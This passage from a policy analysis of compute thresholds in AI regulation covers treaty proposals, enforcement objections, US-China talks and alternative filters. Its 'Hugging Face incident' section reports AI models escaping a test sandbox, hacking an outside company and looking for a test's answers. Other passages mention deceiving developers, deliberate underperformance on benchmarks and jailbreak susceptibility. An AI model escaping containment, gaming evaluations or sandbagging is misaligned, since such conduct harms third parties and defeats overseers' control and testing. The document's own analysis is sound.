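Several proposed international agreements would ban training outright above a compute line. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which give figures. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement is the strictest. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre) would allow much larger runs under licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" that would stop training above a set limit.

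| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Licence or monitoring above | H100 chips to reach the ban in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | 325 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | Not given | 3,250 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 325,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 325,000 |

The 10^25 figure is the least firm. Koopmanschap, who worked on both papers, lists it as a strict limit, but in the proposal it is an example of a ceiling that would trigger more scrutiny.

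Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, is over the two lower limits and well under the two higher ones. The proposed limits for a ban differ by a factor of a thousand, which is a poor starting point for a treaty. Bans also go against Heim and Koessler's advice to keep the duties light, since a mistaken ban deprives the developer of the whole model.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, explains why some people want a ban anyway. Finished models are easy to copy, so no state could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy of one. A sufficiently dangerous model therefore has to be stopped before it is trained. Such a ban needs very reliable verification, because one hidden training run would defeat its purpose. Barnett accepts that comprehensive monitoring may not be relevant to regimes built on company reporting or legal liability, so it is consistent to think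 today's checks are too weak for a ban but adequate for a filter.

### Objections to enforcement

Distributed training could weaken existing checks. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay on AI policy, warns that developers may learn to spread one large run over many sites, each too small to attract attention. Nearly every developer has innocent reasons to want this, such as pooling data centres or easing the strain on a local power grid, so the technique will probably improve. The essay also says that keeping distant chips synchronised is difficult and may not work across data centres with different owners.

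Splitting a training run across sites makes its total compute harder for any one provider to see, though the legal total stays the same because the laws count operations wherever the chips are. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, monitoring smaller clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but thinks competent adversaries might evade the traffic checks. These measures seem excessive for a reporting rule. A large company would still struggle to keep such a run secret from its own staff, which is why most of the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include whistleblower protection.

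States that refuse to join are a bigger problem for a ban than for a filter. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might manage a few such states, but not if they hold enough untracked chips. Governments may also stockpile chips before an agreement begins, or refuse to open military data centres. A shared filter would still give its members information about one another's companies, but not about the developers they may fear most.

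Domestic chip production weakens Belfield's incentive. Huawei already sells its own AI chips, so Belfield's 2024 judgment that independent supply chains were years if not decades away looks too confident for China. But the most advanced production remains concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten report that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that a secret factory couldn't currently produce frontier chips. The threat of being refused chips could still persuade a country that imports them, such as the United Arab Emirates. It has much less force against China, and export controls give China more reason to build its own industry.

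Checking can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. Sastry and colleagues worry that monitoring could expose personal data and commercial secrets. They recommend excluding small-scale computing, using methods that reveal as little as possible and reviewing the controls periodically. A low line is hard to reconcile with excluding small-scale computing. Hyperdimensional estimates that a typical university has at most a few hundred chips, which is about what a 90-day training run of 10^24 operations requires, so enforcing a line at that level would mean monitoring universities.

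The objection that the agreement would concentrate power is harder to answer. The United States and a few of its allies control the chip supply, and whoever decides which countries comply could use that position to favour friendly countries or protect its own companies. Belfield acknowledges that critics could see the agreement as unfair, as many see the NPT, but replies that it at least offers excluded countries a route to chips that current export controls don't. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help, but the same few countries would still control the chip supply.

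### The American and Chinese talks of autumn 2026

The United States and China, whose agreement would matter most, have started talking about AI, but not about compute thresholds. President Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists two results on AI: a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the first a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but said analysts saw value in working groups that might stop disputes from escalating.

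When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement would govern how armed forces use models but wouldn't cover the amount of compute developers use to train them.

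The September list contains no threshold, common counting method or inspections. An incident channel could still help a future filter, since officials already using it to exchange warnings about accidents could also send notices of large training runs. Chips would be harder, because Belfield's bargain would require a deal on both AI chips and export controls. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the two sides left their disputes over these issues unresolved.

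## Testing whether the line catches the right models

Even if every state counted compute the same way and could check the result, a threshold might still miss dangerous models below it and flag harmless ones above it. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. Nobody can calculate either error rate yet because there is no agreed list of dangerous models, so the evidence consists of individual cases, disclosures by developers and forecasts.

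### Dangerous models below the line

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker made the best-known case against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed number to be much use. Small models keep overtaking larger, older ones. Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters, soon did worse on standard tests than Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion. By the 6 × N × D formula, training took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations for Falcon and about 7 × 10^23 for Llama 3 8B. The newer model was 22 times smaller but still used about a fifth of the compute, because Meta trained it on far more text. Comparing sizes therefore exaggerates how much the compute needed for similar performance fell, but a fivefold drop in less than a year is still fast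 compared with the pace of legislation.

Heim and Koessler accept that better algorithms weaken the link between compute and risk. They expect it to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to notice and adjust the threshold. Better algorithms also help the developers with the most chips, so the largest models should stay among the most capable.

Evidence from December 2026 casts doubt on this reply. On 4 December Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish thought outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's compute and credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*,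 a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that the figure includes post-training, so the low totals don't come from leaving out reinforcement learning.

"Most" allows for larger models, and McCandlish gave no figures for individual models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the statement is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos, lists extra training compute as a likely reason for that model's jump in ability, alongside the human research that Anthropic credits. A 10^26 line may well still catch the strongest Claude models but miss many just behind them. Those slightly weaker models are far more capable than any that existed when American officials first chose 10^26 in 2023.

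Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published related evidence on the same day. A month earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies adopt limits based partly on pre-training loss, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but objected that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives the figures for four OpenAI models, where lower loss is better and a higher index means a more capable model:

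| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss by a wide margin, but o1 and o3, which OpenAI trained heavily with reinforcement learning, have higher index scores. Similarly, three successive Claude Sonnet models have nearly identical loss, but their index scores are 130, 133 and 140.

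Kaplan's point about loss also applies to any rule that counts only pre-training compute, such as the one Heim and Koessler proposed. Such a rule would probably rank GPT-4.5 above o3. It would also encourage developers to shift effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns could be more dangerous. Counting cumulative training compute removes much of that incentive, but it could still underrate a model like o3 if an operation used for reinforcement learning adds more capability than one used for pre-training.

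Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a similar break in the wider trend. The best score on Epoch's capability index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Around that time, reasoning models appeared and leading developers turned to reinforcement learning. The timing fits Kaplan's figures but doesn't prove that these changes caused the speedup.

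A model the threshold misses can be a problem without being unusually capable. The Carnegie Endowment (October 2025) pointed out that DeepSeek's latest models fell below California's line. American government testers had found them far easier to hijack, or to trick into ignoring their safety training, than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Compute thresholds can't detect that kind of carelessness, because it depends on where the developer put its effort and hardly at all on how many operations it used.

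### The Hugging Face incident

McCandlish also gave a real example of a miss. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger pre-release model, had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack and had switched off their safety filters. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected them to the outside, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

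California's frontier law, SB 53, didn't require OpenAI to report any of this. By IT之家's account, McCandlish blamed reliance on the 10^26 threshold. The law's definition of a reportable incident is enough to explain the gap without it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds of incident:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that leads to death or injury
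- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds a fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. That looks closer to what happened, but KQED reports that the law excludes the sort of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Nobody was hurt, either. A model trained with a hundred times more compute could have done the same without triggering a report.

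Some of the confusion comes from the word "threshold". Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, an official at the state's emergency office, told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Snow almost certainly meant the seriousness of the incident, since the office later explained that the law wasn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident reportable.

The compute line could have been a second obstacle to reporting the incident. The incident rules cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI, like most developers, keeps its training compute secret, so McCandlish may be right that the models were too small for the law to cover. But lowering the line to 10^25 wouldn't have made this incident reportable.

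California's own response mostly concerns what developers must do. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations that the state published on 18 November, including wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and a power to order emergency shutdowns. The headline proposals don't include a different compute threshold. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had already asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed. A country that copies California's threshold and incident definition would also copy this gap.

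### Harmless models above the line

False alarms become more common as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed each line by the end of 2028, with 90% intervals.

| Line | Models counted so far | Forecast for the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | More than 30 by mid-2025, by Epoch AI's count | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 | A handful by 2026 | 45 to 148 |

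The number of new models above each compute threshold is expected to rise every year. Officials who carefully read a few dozen safety reports in 2026 might have hundreds to read by 2029, mostly about models that no longer stand out.

McCandlish's statement is a reason for caution about such counts, which depend on outside estimates of compute. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic first trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations, but lowered the guess after the statement. If other developers are as efficient as Anthropic, fewer models have crossed 10^26 than outsiders believe, and the line would produce fewer false alarms and more misses than the forecast suggests.

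Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOPs. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that this would impose costs on start-ups and independent developers that larger rivals could absorb more easily. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports the argument that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOPs that leading models use.

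That comparison is hard to reconcile with McCandlish's figures, since some frontier models used less than 10^26. Independent developers also seem unlikely to cross 10^25 often, since Heim and Koessler estimate that such a run costs $7 million. A well-funded start-up could afford it, though, so part of Sacks's objection stands, and that part will get stronger as computing gets cheaper.

McCandlish's statement four days later addresses the suspicion that Anthropic wants to burden its rivals. According to IT之家's summary, McCandlish says the lower line would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors and so more of its models would newly come within the rules. Anthropic considers that reasonable. The statement is a fair answer about motives, but it doesn't cover what a start-up would have to pay.

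A test of company size addresses that cost directly. California's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added one to avoid "over-burdening smaller startups", requiring $100 million in annual revenue as well as the compute. The legislature raised the figure to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns, according to a later committee analysis. If a 10^25 line kept the $500 million test, a start-up with a 2 × 10^25 model and little revenue would escape the fuller duties. Whether Sacks is right about start-ups depends more on the revenue test than on the compute figure.

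### Which way to move the line

Rising algorithmic efficiency, meaning that training methods yield more capability from the same amount of compute, is a reason to lower a threshold over time. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models that took different tests on one scale, finds somewhat faster improvement.

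At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take the following amount 38 months later, in December 2026:

10^26 ÷ 2^(38/8) ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

To keep covering models of the same capability, a regulator would have had to lower the threshold about 27-fold. This estimate is rough because Ho and colleagues' range for the halving time is about 5 to 14 months, which implies a cut of between sevenfold and nearly 200-fold. Anthropic's proposed tenfold cut is near the low end of that range. The estimate is also based on pre-training, so it leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning.

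Other changes are reasons to raise the threshold. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford a given amount of compute, so a fixed threshold gradually covers firms that lawmakers meant to exempt. Regulators also learn which models are harmless. By December 2026, the public had used models trained with around 10^25 operations for more than three years, and a government may reasonably decide that another model of the same ability needs no special attention.

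These pressures don't cancel out, because they apply to different models. A 2023 model and a 2026 model may both have taken 5 × 10^25 operations to train, but the newer one is much more capable. Raising the line to exempt the old model also exempts the new one. A law could address this by setting a lower line for models trained after a certain date, but that would make the rule more complicated.

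Whichever direction a state chooses, it has to act fairly quickly. California's technology department will report every year from 2027 on whether the state should change its thresholds, but only the legislature can change them. The legislature removed a clause that would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a developer by regulation. Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that new California laws usually take effect the following January, and can take effect sooner only through a special route such as a two-thirds vote. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, it falls almost threefold during a one-year wait.

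The EU can move faster. The Commission may amend the 10^25 figure by a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. South Korea set its threshold by decree, so the government can change it without a new statute. If these governments agreed to change their thresholds together under present procedures, they would have to wait for the slowest.

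A treaty could set up a quicker way to change the line. Under the Montreal Protocol, the agreement that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, members can vote to tighten existing limits if they can't reach consensus. The change binds all of them six months after they receive formal notice. States could use the same procedure for a compute line if they accept that a majority may overrule them.

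### Alternatives to a fixed line

States could also choose a filter that needs correcting less often, but each option would require them to agree on something else difficult.

| Filter | What states would have to agree on | How quickly it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute line | One number and one way of counting | A year or more through legislatures; about six months with a treaty vote |
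| Line relative to the largest run | The ratio, and a trusted record of the largest run | Automatically with each new record; the ratio needs a vote |
| Compute and capability tests | The tests, the pass marks and who runs them | Within months, if a technical body may replace old tests |
| Compute and number of users | Who counts as a user, including users of other companies' apps | Counts update monthly; the cut-off needs a vote |
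| Compute and revenue | Currency, accounting rules and how to treat parent companies | Revenue updates yearly; the cut-off needs a vote |

A relative line would keep regulators' workload steady. Kumar and Manning forecast that 14 to 16 models a year would fall within a factor of ten of the largest run to date, with little change through 2028. But the line would rise with every record, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower it. If the largest run is 10^27, as Sacks suggests, the line would be 10^26 and would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026. One company could also raise the line for everyone by training a single very large model. States would also need to know how much compute the largest run used, which its developer may keep secret. A relative line suits a regulator with a small staff who wants to study only the leading models, but it is a poor way to track a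 fixed danger.

A law that adds a second test to compute can require both tests to be met or accept either one. Requiring both, such as exceeding the compute line and having many users, produces fewer false alarms but more misses than compute alone. Accepting either has the opposite effect. California's fuller duties apply only when both the compute and revenue tests are met, so the revenue test can't help with the models that McCandlish describes. The Commission's power to designate a model below 10^25 works more like accepting either test.

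The most direct way to catch models that the compute line misses is for a regulator to also examine any model that scores above a set level on cheap public benchmarks, perhaps combined into a single index. Developers could still make their models score badly on purpose. Rival states would also be reluctant to show one another the questions in more sensitive tests, such as those for help with biological weapons, because a good test of weapons knowledge is partly a guide to it. They might find it easier to recognize the results of one another's national testing institutes than to write a shared test.

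A threshold based on user numbers, like the one in the EU's Digital Services Act, would miss a model that a company uses only internally. It would have missed the pre-release model in the Hugging Face incident, for example, which did its damage before it had any customers.

Revenue is easy to check from audited accounts, but an international test based on it could miss state laboratories and military projects, which may have no revenue. Governments are likely to worry about those developers at least as much as about companies.

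A Californian bill would select companies instead. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that it would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories and limit the share of their computing power they devote to self-improving AI systems. The state's emergency office would adjust the limits every quarter, far faster than a legislature could. Countries would find this hard to copy together, because they would have to agree on how to measure which laboratories move fastest, and any government whose companies made the list would have a reason to dispute the result.
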